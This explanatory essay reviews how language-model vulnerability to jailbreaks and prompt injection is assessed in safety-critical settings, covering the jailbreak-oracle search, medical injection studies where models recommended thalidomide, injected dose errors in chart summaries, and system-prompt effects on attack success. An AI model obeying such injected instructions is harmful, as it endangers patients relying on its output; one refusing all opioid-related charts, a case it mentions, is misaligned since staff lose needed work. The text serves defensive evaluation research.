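# Why safety-critical uses of language models lack a systematic way to assess their vulnerabilities

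## Jailbreaks, vulnerability assessment and the argument that a gap exists

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots, coding assistants and the "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer all run on such models. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, but users keep finding inputs that get past the refusal. This mostly embarrasses the company when the chatbot only writes poems, but it matters more in safety-critical uses, where a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious damage.

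Several research groups argue that there is not yet a systematic way to assess how easily an attacker can make a given model misbehave. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) calls this lack a "critical security gap". The paper, by four computer scientists at Northeastern University, appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026. Much of its argument depends on how these models produce text.

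### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can run to hundreds of thousands of entries. A separate rule, the decoding strategy, then picks one of them. The program adds that token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and goes on like this until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many smaller probabilities. For a prompt p and an answer r with tokens r₁ to rₙ:

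P(r | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The simplest decoding strategy, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt in principle gives the same answer every time. Deployed models typically sample instead, drawing the next token at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature favors the more probable tokens more strongly, while raising it makes the output more varied. Default settings differ between developers. Lin and colleagues list a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6 for Meta's Llama 3.1, and a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 64 and a temperature of 1.0 for Google's Gemma 3.

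These decoding settings can affect whether a test reveals a compliant answer. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, a model assigns 95% probability to a token that opens a refusal, 1% to a token that opens a compliant answer, and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding always starts with the refusal. Top-p sampling at 0.9 does too, because the refusal token alone exceeds the 90% threshold. Top-k sampling with k = 10 keeps the compliant token as an option, so about one answer in a hundred starts with it. A tester who repeats the request ten times still has about a 90% chance of missing the compliant answer.

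### How developers train a model to refuse

After pretraining, a language model will continue a dangerous request much as it continues any other text, so developers train it further. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Because the raters prefer refusals to harmful answers, the language model becomes more likely to refuse harmful requests.

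This training only changes probabilities. The model contains no code that checks a request against a list, and a harmful answer often remains possible but less likely. Lin and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that the training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model can also refuse and then comply. They give an example of a model that was asked for a social media thread "proving" that global warming is a hoax, declined in its first sentence, and then wrote the thread.

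Many developers put further safeguards around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring, in addition to safety training.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, write this as a formula. Take a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to it and sends the result. The jailbreak succeeds if

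Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. It compares the answer with the original request P, because the transformed text may look nothing like P. The survey sorts the transformations into seven classes, including small surface edits to the text, attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, and conversations that approach the forbidden content over several turns.

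The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of tested requests, that the judge counts as successful attacks. The choice of judge can move such figures a great deal. When Lin and colleagues tried out judges on a small Llama 2 model, the share of prompts for which they found a jailbreak went from 35% with a word filter to 70% with a small language model in the same role. (The judge also steers their search, so some of that difference may come from better steering.)

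A success rate also assumes a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. Xu and colleagues separate black-box attackers, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box attackers, who can read its parameters. They leave out attackers who can retrain the model. A hospital that rents a model over the internet mostly has to worry about black-box attackers. If it runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers, it also faces white-box attackers, since anyone can download the same model and study its parameters.

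A prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, to turn the model against the user's purpose. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a referral letter that contains a hidden order to leave out an allergy. The doctor has done nothing wrong, and the attacker never had access to the assistant. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public classification of types of programming mistake, has an entry that covers this. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the entry, which attributes the fault to the product building its prompts in a way that prevents the model from telling outside input from the developer's directives.

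Some writers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, as 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* does in its opening lines. The distinction is worth keeping for safety-critical work because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an injection, and a nurse or a plant operator has little reason to attack her own tool.

### What an assessment of ordinary software involves

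A vulnerability assessment is a repeatable procedure for finding a system's weaknesses, rating them and recording what was and was not covered. When a hospital checks its network, for example, staff first list every program and its version. A scanner then compares that inventory with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999 according to Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*. Each CVE entry gives one flaw an identifier, so that the vendor and the hospital can be sure they mean the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) provides a severity score from 0 to 10. The non-profit FIRST owns CVSS, and the latest version is 4.0 according to Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS*. Staff install the repaired versions, starting with the worst flaws, and run the scan again.

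The procedure finds only flaws that somebody has already reported, so a hospital with a clean scan may still have others. But it gives a definite answer about whether the reported flaws are present, and two competent teams should get the same answer.

Much of this does not work when the weakness lies in learned behaviour. A hospital can still inventory its models and their versions, but it would also have to record the decoding settings, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the documents the model can read and the tools it can operate, because each of these can change what the model does.

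The CVE catalogue is a worse fit for jailbreaks. According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, CVE policy requires a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is still doing what its parameters make it do, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile query. It compares this with an attack that extracts secrets from a database through a poorly secured website, where the database itself works as intended. It adds that practically every model is open to such attacks, so a separate identifier for each model would not give users any information they could act on. The only exception it allows is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training.

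This is a reasonable rule for bookkeeping, but it is less convincing as a description of where the weakness is. Lin and colleagues ran the same search on eight models, each with its default settings, and found jailbreaks for 7% of the prompts on one model and 95% on another. That difference would matter to somebody choosing between the two models, and no flaw in a surrounding application explains it.

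Repair and retesting are harder too. A developer can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but cannot fix a jailbreak by replacing a faulty line of code. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reject this view, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Retesting a model shows how often a problem occurs, whereas a software scan gives a yes or a no. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) gave this as one of two reasons why software security's disclosure routines do not carry over directly to machine learning, where an issue must meet a threshold of statistical validity before it counts as one. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore asks anyone who reports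 a bad output to state how often it appears for relevant prompts.

### Whether identifiers and scores now reach language models

Some flaws in products built around language models now have CVE identifiers. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 1 October 2025 record that a working group on AI had drafted a playbook on when a flaw in an AI system should get one. The group covered prompt injection and stressed that most issues arise in applications, not in the models themselves. This seems to match practice. GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities under the prompt-injection entry, and the newest, from October 2026, concerns GitLab, a platform for software developers. Other recent work on CVE and AI has a different subject. A forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July dealt with the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI tools now find.

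A way to report flaws in the models is only starting to emerge. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a system released in July that sends a single report to every party that needs it. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive the reports at the time. The system can send reports to CERT/CC, a long-standing centre for coordinating software repairs. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the centre's staff can issue CVE identifiers and public notes for the reports they receive.

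Severity scores have moved faster, at least for hacking. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with the remark that no agreed framework existed. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores add up to a provisional level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
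- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the first score is zero, scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as serious because, the example assumes, no other tool could find it. The same behaviour rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

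By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released the first version of its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, and *Explained* (Kumari) reports that it too deals with cybersecurity safeguards. OWASP, a software security foundation, has a scoring scheme for AI agents. Despite these efforts, developers still follow the older practice of each grading the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work with people who find jailbreaks, complain that the rubrics are opaque and differ so much that one company may give its top severity rating to a finding that another would rate very low.

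The claim that language model vulnerabilities have no identifiers or severity scores was close to true in early 2025 but is now too strong. However, a severity scale rates only jailbreaks that somebody has already found. It doesn't help find new ones or show how much of the model's behaviour anyone has examined. Both jailbreak scales also concern hacking, so a hospital could not use either to rate a model that omits a patient's allergy.

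### The argument, step by step

Lin and colleagues do not number their steps. Laid out one at a time, they are these:

1. Organisations increasingly deploy language models in safety-critical applications.
2. Jailbreaks can make these models give harmful or prohibited answers in spite of their safety training.
3. Present testing is inconsistent. Researchers do not agree on what a judge should count, and most evaluations look at the single greedy answer to each prompt, although deployed models sample.
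4. As a result, weaknesses often come to light through public incidents, when a test before release could have caught them.
5. Therefore a critical security gap exists: there is no systematic way to assess how vulnerable a model is.

The first premise has the least support. The paper states it in the opening sentence without giving an example. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, makes the same claim, naming finance, healthcare and transportation. The experiments by Lin and colleagues do not test the premise either, since they put 128 general harmful requests to eight openly available models, none of them in use in a hospital or a control room.

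The second premise is well established if "harmful" means what developers train models to refuse. But a hospital may worry more about other failures, such as a model giving the wrong dose in answer to an honest question. That error is not a jailbreak, and refusal training does not prevent it.

Premise 3 matters most to the argument and has the best support. Xu and colleagues conclude much the same from their own survey, finding that evaluations remain fragmented and tend to reduce everything to the attack success rate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that developers run thousands of jailbreak attempts on a model and use the results to decide whether to release it. But they object that nobody can tell what those attempts missed or compare one developer's results with another's.

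They cite two incidents to support premise 4. In the first, described in a blog post, users jailbroke ChatGPT on the day of its release, which fits the premise. In the second, according to a news report, New York City's official chatbot told businesses to break the law, but that was bad advice and involved no attacker. Two examples, neither from a safety-critical use, cannot show how often weaknesses first surface in public.

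The conclusion depends more on the third premise than on the first. There would be no gap without the third, but without the first the gap would only be harder to call critical.

Those who accept that a gap exists disagree about how to fill it. Lin and colleagues want to search the answers a model could give to a prompt and report whether any harmful answer exceeds a set likelihood. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes a standard benchmark that measures how far each system's performance falls when attacked versions replace plain requests. Other researchers trust only adaptive attackers, testers who know the defence and change their method in response to it. Still others would assess the whole system, including its filters, permissions and human reviewers, and present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough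 for a stated use.

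## Safety-critical uses, and whether tests of a general model apply to them

Lin and colleagues do not survey safety-critical use, so evidence for their first premise must come from elsewhere. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim, that organisations increasingly deploy language models within "critical national infrastructure". They cite four references for this but give no figures. That description would cover both a model that drafts purchase orders at a power station and one that operates its breakers, though only the second could directly hurt somebody.

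A discussion paper published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 2026 proposes a way to tell such cases apart. It covers medical devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images. According to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026), the risk depends on how strongly the tool directs people towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and on how much damage a wrong output could do. The FDA wrote this for medicine, but the same two criteria would also distinguish between uses in a factory or a vehicle.

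### What hospitals use language models for

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, based on the answers of 2,203 hospitals to a survey that ran from April to October. The share using generative AI tools built into the hospital's record system was 61%, roughly double the 31.5% reported for a year earlier in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025).

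Hospitals mostly use generative AI for writing. In 73% of hospitals, software turns a recording of the consultation into a clinical note. Hospitals also use generative AI to draft messages to patients (42%), write discharge summaries (34%) and summarise charts when nurses change shift (33%), and 32% have a chatbot for patients. In addition, 54% reported using AI for clinical decision support, but that question also covered older predictive software, so the share that involves language models is unknown.

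A shift summary falls somewhere in the middle on the FDA's two questions. It contains no instructions, but the next nurse acts on it, and a patient can die if it omits an allergy. The danger depends on whether someone checks the summary against the chart, and the published figures don't show this. They count every hospital that has a tool equally, whether one ward tried it or the whole hospital relies on it.

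The first premise therefore holds in American hospitals, at least in a modest form. Hospitals there widely use language models for tasks where an error could reach a patient. This does not establish whether the models also make decisions.

### Pilots and products closer to the decision

In December 2025 Utah began a pilot in which patients renew prescriptions through an AI system from the start-up Doctronic. State and federal law do not ordinarily let an AI program handle prescriptions, but according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. The system may renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for up to 90 days. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it may not start a new drug, change a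 treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot after seven months. Doctronic had limited it to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines, and it was still in its first phase, which requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request. During the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They also agreed with 69% of its decisions not to renew and called the rest overly cautious. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the patients were ordinary users who weren't trying to mislead the system.

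In the second phase, the company will check only a 10% sample of the decisions. The model would then be in a safety-critical role much more clearly than in the first phase. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend it. The state instead set up a joint working group with the board.

A second product keeps its language model out of the dangerous step of calculating a dose. The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with diabetes adjust their insulin, on 23 December 2025. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the company announced the clearance only in June 2026, when it was starting its first deployments at health systems. Steptoe, another law firm, explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor,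 while the language model handles the conversation. A jailbreak should therefore not affect the calculation, although a manipulated model might still misstate the result to the patient.

Some hospitals also give staff a general-purpose chatbot with no medical product built around it. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* describes a trial in which an internal medicine division used ChatGPT Enterprise for two months.

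In these examples, the widely used models mostly write documents, while the model that recommends prescription renewals is in a pilot in Utah, where a doctor signs the renewals. The widely used models are "increasingly deployed in safety-critical applications" if an uncorrected document counts as safety-critical. If the phrase means that a model's output takes effect without a person or a fixed rule in between, the Utah pilot does not yet meet that definition.

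### Attacks on models giving medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make commercial models recommend harmful treatments. They wrote 12 consultations, and five clinicians graded each by how much harm the attacker's chosen advice could do. In one of the milder cases, the attacker wanted the model to recommend red ginseng to a patient with diabetes. In one of the most harmful, the attacker wanted it to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

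Each consultation ran for six turns. In the attacked version, the researchers' software added hidden instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. The attack succeeded if the model's main recommendation, made at the fourth turn, was unsafe or contraindicated. The researchers ran every consultation three times with the attack and three times without it on each of three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), for a total of 108 attacked dialogues and 108 ordinary ones.

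The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the ordinary ones (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. In 75 dialogues, the unsafe advice persisted at the sixth turn, after a question about safety.

Small models are cheaper and usually weaker, so in October 2025 Lee and colleagues also tried a refined attack on three flagship models. They ran only the thalidomide consultation, five times per model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. None of the models recommended it without the attack.

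The gap between 102 and 4 is so large that the overall result is hard to explain away. The finer figures are less reliable. Five failures out of five is weak evidence about the exact rate, because a model that failed only 55% of the time would still fail all five about one time in twenty. The 108 attacked dialogues also come from only 12 consultations. The paper's breakdown by harm level gives 36 attacked dialogues for the gravest category and 45 for the next one down, but its own list of consultations implies the reverse. The figure of 91.7% for "extremely high-harm" cases depends on that breakdown.

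The flagship test's threat model is another reason for caution. The attacker has malicious code in the patient's browser that rewrites messages on their way to the model. Such an attacker could probably also rewrite the model's answer on its way back, which would make the model's robustness irrelevant. The result matters more for weaker attackers, who can only plant text in a document or web page that the model will read. Lee and colleagues did not test such a route themselves, though they point out that other researchers have demonstrated some. Their test also had no clinician reading the answers, whereas the first phase of the Utah pilot would have one.

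### Attacks on models doing industrial paperwork

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers prompt injection in industrial tasks, including quality-control inspection, procurement, customs classification and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need repair). Of 3,000 injection trials, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The average success rate varied fairly little between tasks, from 59.0% for customs classification to 70.4% for quality-control inspection.

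The attacker's goal mattered more than the task. Attempts to falsify the output worked in 97% of the predictive maintenance trials. Attempts to suppress information worked in only 27% of those trials, but in 78% of the quality-control trials. An engineer who plans repairs from such forecasts would need to know the 97% rate, because the overall rate of 65.1% would lead her to greatly underestimate the risk.

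These experiments, in which models read doctored documents, show that the problem Lee and colleagues found also occurs outside medicine. They do not show that any factory lets a model decide alone when to service a machine, and a false forecast can injure people only if someone acts on it.

### Why a wrong dose is not a jailbreak score

In early 2026 the security firm Mindgard attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), Mindgard's researchers got the chatbot to state the standard dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, which is triple the typical level for most adults.

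Doctronic replied that none of this could have produced a prescription. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (2026) that text from one chat session does not authorise a drug or change the system for anyone else. The company also excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes, and Mindgard had not tested the version used in the Utah pilot. Utah's AI office noted the findings and judged that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That seems fair, but it does not cover the atypical users Mindgard's report was about.

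The same error would be more dangerous in a setting without those protections. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise charts when patients move between wards. One patient's chart lists 10 milligrams of an opioid every 12 hours, but an instruction injected into a document in the file causes the model to write 30. The rest of the summary is correct, and a tired nurse gives the higher dose. Opioids slow breathing, and a patient who is not used to them may stop breathing altogether after an overdose.

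A benchmark that measures refusals would not record this failure. It is built from requests that a model ought to refuse, and a request to summarise a chart is not one of them. If someone did add it, the judge would probably pass the answer, because a line about 30 milligrams of a licensed painkiller contains nothing forbidden and might give the right dose for another patient. Only a judge with access to the chart could detect the mistake. A benchmark that compares a model's acceptable answers before and after an attack would count both summaries as acceptable and report no loss.

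A refusal benchmark can even score hazardous behaviour as safe. A model that refused to summarise any patient chart mentioning opioids would look perfectly safe on the benchmark, but it would create a hazard on the ward by leaving staff without a summary.

Maple and colleagues test eleven categories of forbidden content, including indiscriminate weapons, hate and violent crime. The safety benchmark their jailbreak test is based on also has a category for specialised advice, the one closest to medicine, but the jailbreak test leaves it out. The omission is sensible in a test of whether a model keeps refusing under attack, and is a problem only when a buyer treats the score as a measure of clinical safety. A test of forbidden content would also miss industrial failures, because a model that reports "bearing wear within tolerance" when the bearing is badly worn breaks no content rule.

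The two kinds of harm overlap a little. In the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attacked dialogues, but it recommended ginseng for diabetes every time. The researchers suspect that layered safeguards, possibly including a keyword filter, caused the refusals. Such safeguards can catch a few notorious drugs, but they can't detect a wrong number given for the right drug.

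### How an ordinary system prompt changes the score

Even when the concern is forbidden content, a published score may not describe the model that a hospital runs. A model in service usually has a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and tells the model, for example, that it assists discharge nurses. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much such a prompt can change an attack's success when everything else stays the same.

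Park and colleagues tested seven openly available models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests and three known attacks: one black-box, one white-box and one gray-box, which uses the model's token probabilities but not its parameters. They prepared each attack against the model in its default configuration, then sent exactly the same text to the same model under five other system prompts. These prompts came from personality research and assigned the model traits such as conscientiousness or extraversion, with no mention of safety. GPT-4 scored the answers, and only a 10 out of 10 counted as a success. Decoding was deterministic, so random sampling cannot explain the differences in results.

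The table gives the attack success rate in the default configuration, followed by the lowest and highest rates under the five personality prompts, as Park and colleagues report them.

| Model | Black-box attack | Gray-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% (0–8%) | 2% (10–58%) | 16% (16–18%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% (0–14%) | 14% (6–38%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% (4–6%) | 88% (72–84%) | 0% (0–0%) |
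| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% (2–12%) | 90% (38–86%) | 54% (2–58%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% (12–18%) | 92% (90–96%) | 86% (76–90%) |
| Mistral 7B | 16% (12–26%) | 98% (92–100%) | 8% (8–20%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 36% (26–40%) | 96% (94–98%) | 82% (82–86%) |

In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one prompt raised the attack's success rate. The largest increase was for Llama 2 7B under the gray-box attack, where a prompt telling the model to be conscientious raised the success rate from 2% to 58% of 50 requests. A prompt can also protect a model. One lowered the success rate of the white-box attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without an attack, none succeeded under any prompt.

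Few hospitals will instruct a model to be extraverted, so the second experiment, which used 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared online, is closer to practice. Park and colleagues ran the gray-box attack on two models with these prompts. On Llama 2 7B, the attack's default success rate was 2%, and all 15 prompts raised it, to between 10% and 86%. On Llama 2 13B, the default rate was 14%, and the rates with the prompts ranged from 4% to 64%. A data analyst prompt raised the rate from 2% to 74% on the smaller model but lowered it from 14% to 12% on the larger one.

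A hospital cannot reliably tell from the meaning of its prompt whether the prompt will raise or lower the attack success rate. The researchers reworded each of five personality prompts ten times for Llama 2 13B. The order of the personalities stayed the same on average, so meaning has some effect. But the original "agreeable" prompt lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its rewordings averaged 18.4%, so testing only the original would have wrongly suggested that agreeableness protects the model.

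Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on that model's internal activity just before it began to answer. The classifier distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with very few errors. System prompts that shifted this activity further in the "success" direction also had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six configurations. The researchers do not claim that the shift causes the failures, but the pattern makes it harder to dismiss the differences in success rates as noise from a small set of requests.

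They propose a second number to publish beside the success rate, the State Sensitivity Indicator:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates across system prompts)

Under the gray-box attack, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B look almost equally weak by default, at 88% and 90%. An SSI of 1 means that the prompt made no difference to the rate. The two models' SSI values differ more, at 0.88 and 0.62, because Llama 3.1 8B's rate drops to 38% under one of the prompts.

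It is uncertain how far this applies to a hospital. The models are small and old, and they were tested without the external filters that many commercial services add. The most striking result may also be fragile, because Llama 2 7B stayed at 0% under every prompt on two other sets of harmful requests. For those sets, Park and colleagues used a cruder judge that looks for refusal phrases. In their own check, its errors were mostly false successes, so it probably did not miss a jump of 56 points. Other models still varied on those sets, with Llama 2 13B ranging from 7% to 50% on one of them.

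Personality prompts also changed the black-box results much less than the gray-box results, by no more than 14 percentage points. A hospital that rents its model may therefore face a smaller shift than the headline figure suggests. If a hospital runs an open model itself, the other two columns are relevant as well.

### What this means for a hospital with a published score

Hospitals seldom run a model in the configuration its developer tested. Among US hospitals with generative AI, 85% reported in the 2025 survey that they had tools from third parties. A third party may well take a model from one of the large developers and add its own system prompt, and the hospital may add another. If the developer then publishes a success rate of 2%, that figure applies to a different configuration from the one the hospital uses. The hospital's rate could be higher or lower, and Park and colleagues' results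 provide no formula for calculating it from the developer's.

The part of the problem that concerns forbidden content is fairly easy to remedy. The hospital, or more realistically its supplier, can repeat the test with the real system prompt in place. Park and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which set of prompts a general evaluation ought to cover. That is a difficulty for a benchmark that has to serve everyone, but a hospital knows its own prompts and probably has only a handful. It would need to repeat the test after each rewording, given what happened with the agreeable prompt.

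### The general test as a first screen

Defenders of general benchmarks can accept all this and still recommend them as a first screen. The main argument comes from Maple and colleagues, who separate the harm an attacker wants from the technique used to achieve it, so that the same technique can serve any harmful goal. If a well-known technique overcomes the refusals on which a model's developer spent most effort, there is little reason to expect the model to resist it when the attacker wants a wrong dose instead.

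Park and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of this argument for changes of system prompt, and in them a bad default score was a more reliable guide than a good one. In seven of their 21 pairings the default success rate was above 80%, and it stayed at 38% or higher under every personality prompt, so a buyer would have been right to reject those models on the default score. In another seven pairings the default rate was 4% or lower. Six of these stayed at 14% or below under every personality prompt, and the seventh is the one that reached 58%.

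A good score is even weaker evidence that a model will avoid operational harm. A model can refuse every request for help building a weapon and still copy a false dose from a doctored letter, because its users normally want it to copy letters faithfully. Copying the dose does not trigger the refusal training that produced the good score.

A hospital could reasonably use a general benchmark to rule out the weakest models and then test the rest on its own tasks. Those tests have to start from the outcomes that would hurt its patients, with clinicians deciding beforehand which answers count as dangerous, much as Lee and colleagues did for their 12 consultations. Hospitals probably cannot leave this testing to regulators yet. Lee and colleagues found no requirement for attack testing in the American or European rules on medical devices, and in August 2026 the FDA was still asking the public how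 it should regulate devices built on generative AI.

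## The case for searching the answers a model could give

Lee and colleagues ran each of their attacked consultations three times, and Park and colleagues judged one answer per request. Both measured the answers a model happened to give. Lin and colleagues argue that a test should instead establish which harmful answers the model could give, including rare ones.

### Why a few sampled answers can mislead

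The slides for their conference talk give the example of a request for instructions to make a highly toxic chemical. The model refuses in slightly different words each time until sample 1,431, which contains the instructions. If such an answer came up once in 1,431 attempts on average, a tester who sent the request 100 times would have about a 93% chance of seeing only refusals. A public service that received the request 10,000 times would give out the instructions about seven times.

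Refusal training makes unsafe answers rarer but does not remove them. However many refusals testers see, they cannot tell how many unsafe answers remain, so Lin and colleagues conclude that "finite sampling cannot establish safety".

Rare answers matter for two reasons. An attacker who wants one set of instructions can resend the same request thousands of times and needs only one success. Even without an attacker, a hospital model that summarises thousands of charts a week will give some of its rare answers.

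Most jailbreak research varies the prompt, trying one wording after another and looking at a single answer to each. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attackers didn't think of the right wording. Searching the answers means keeping the prompt fixed and exploring the range of answers the model could give. By using the same prompts, decoding strategy and standard for how likely an answer must be, a developer could compare a model before and after a new defence, or two attacks against the same model.

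### The jailbreak oracle problem

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, an earlier version of the same paper, turned this idea into a problem with a yes-or-no answer. It has five ingredients:

- a language model M
- a decoding strategy D
- a prompt p
- a judge J, where J(p, r) = 1 if the answer r is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not
- a likelihood threshold τ, which depends on the length of the answer

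The problem is to decide whether there is an answer r for which

Pr_D(r | M, p) ≥ τ(|r|) and J(p, r) = 1

where |r| is the number of tokens in r. A jailbreak oracle is a procedure that solves this. It returns "Sat", together with the harmful answer, or "Unsat" if no such answer exists.

A fixed number would not work as the threshold, because every additional token makes an answer less probable. A threshold strict enough to mean something for ten tokens would exclude practically every answer of 200. Lin and colleagues therefore compare a harmful answer with other answers of the same length. They define the n-token response likelihood as

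L_n(M, p, D) = E[Pr_D(r₁ … rₙ | M, p)]

which is the average probability of the first n tokens, taken over answers of at least n tokens that the model itself generates. The threshold is a fraction ε of that average:

τ(n) = ε × L_n(M, p, D)

With ε = 1, a harmful answer counts only if it is at least as likely as the average answer of its length. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁴ also includes harmful answers up to 10,000 times less likely than that average.

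In the earlier version, the researchers estimated L_n from a sample of harmless prompts, although the formula refers to the prompt under test. The average is also weighted heavily towards a model's most predictable answers, so it can be far from typical. If a model opens one answer in ten with the same 20 tokens, those answers alone make L_20 at least 0.01, however improbable all its other openings are.

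### How BOA searches

The problem is trivial under greedy decoding, which gives only one answer to judge, but intractable under sampling. With ten options for each token, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-token answers, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about three million years. The slides put the real search at k²⁰⁰ possible answers, for 200-token answers with k options per token.

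Lin and colleagues built BOA, a system that searches only part of this space and tries to start with the most promising part. It first draws some complete answers by ordinary sampling, which is enough if a harmful answer is fairly common. If the judge finds nothing, BOA starts a prioritised search. It keeps a queue of unfinished answers, scores each by how likely it seems to end in a jailbreak, and extends the one with the highest score. It discards unfinished answers that have become too improbable. The search ends when the judge classifies an answer as a jailbreak, the queue is empty, or time runs out.

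### What the searches found

For the conference version, Lin and colleagues gave BOA 600 seconds for each of the 128 harmful requests and set ε to 10⁻⁴. The discovery rate is the share of requests for which BOA found a jailbreak. Across the eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), it ranged from 7.03% on Llama 2 7B to 95.31% on the most vulnerable model.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the search found a jailbreak for 31 prompts (24.2%), while plain sampling found one for 15 (11.7%). Plain sampling would have shown that the model was vulnerable, but a tester who relied on it would have greatly underestimated how many prompts were affected.

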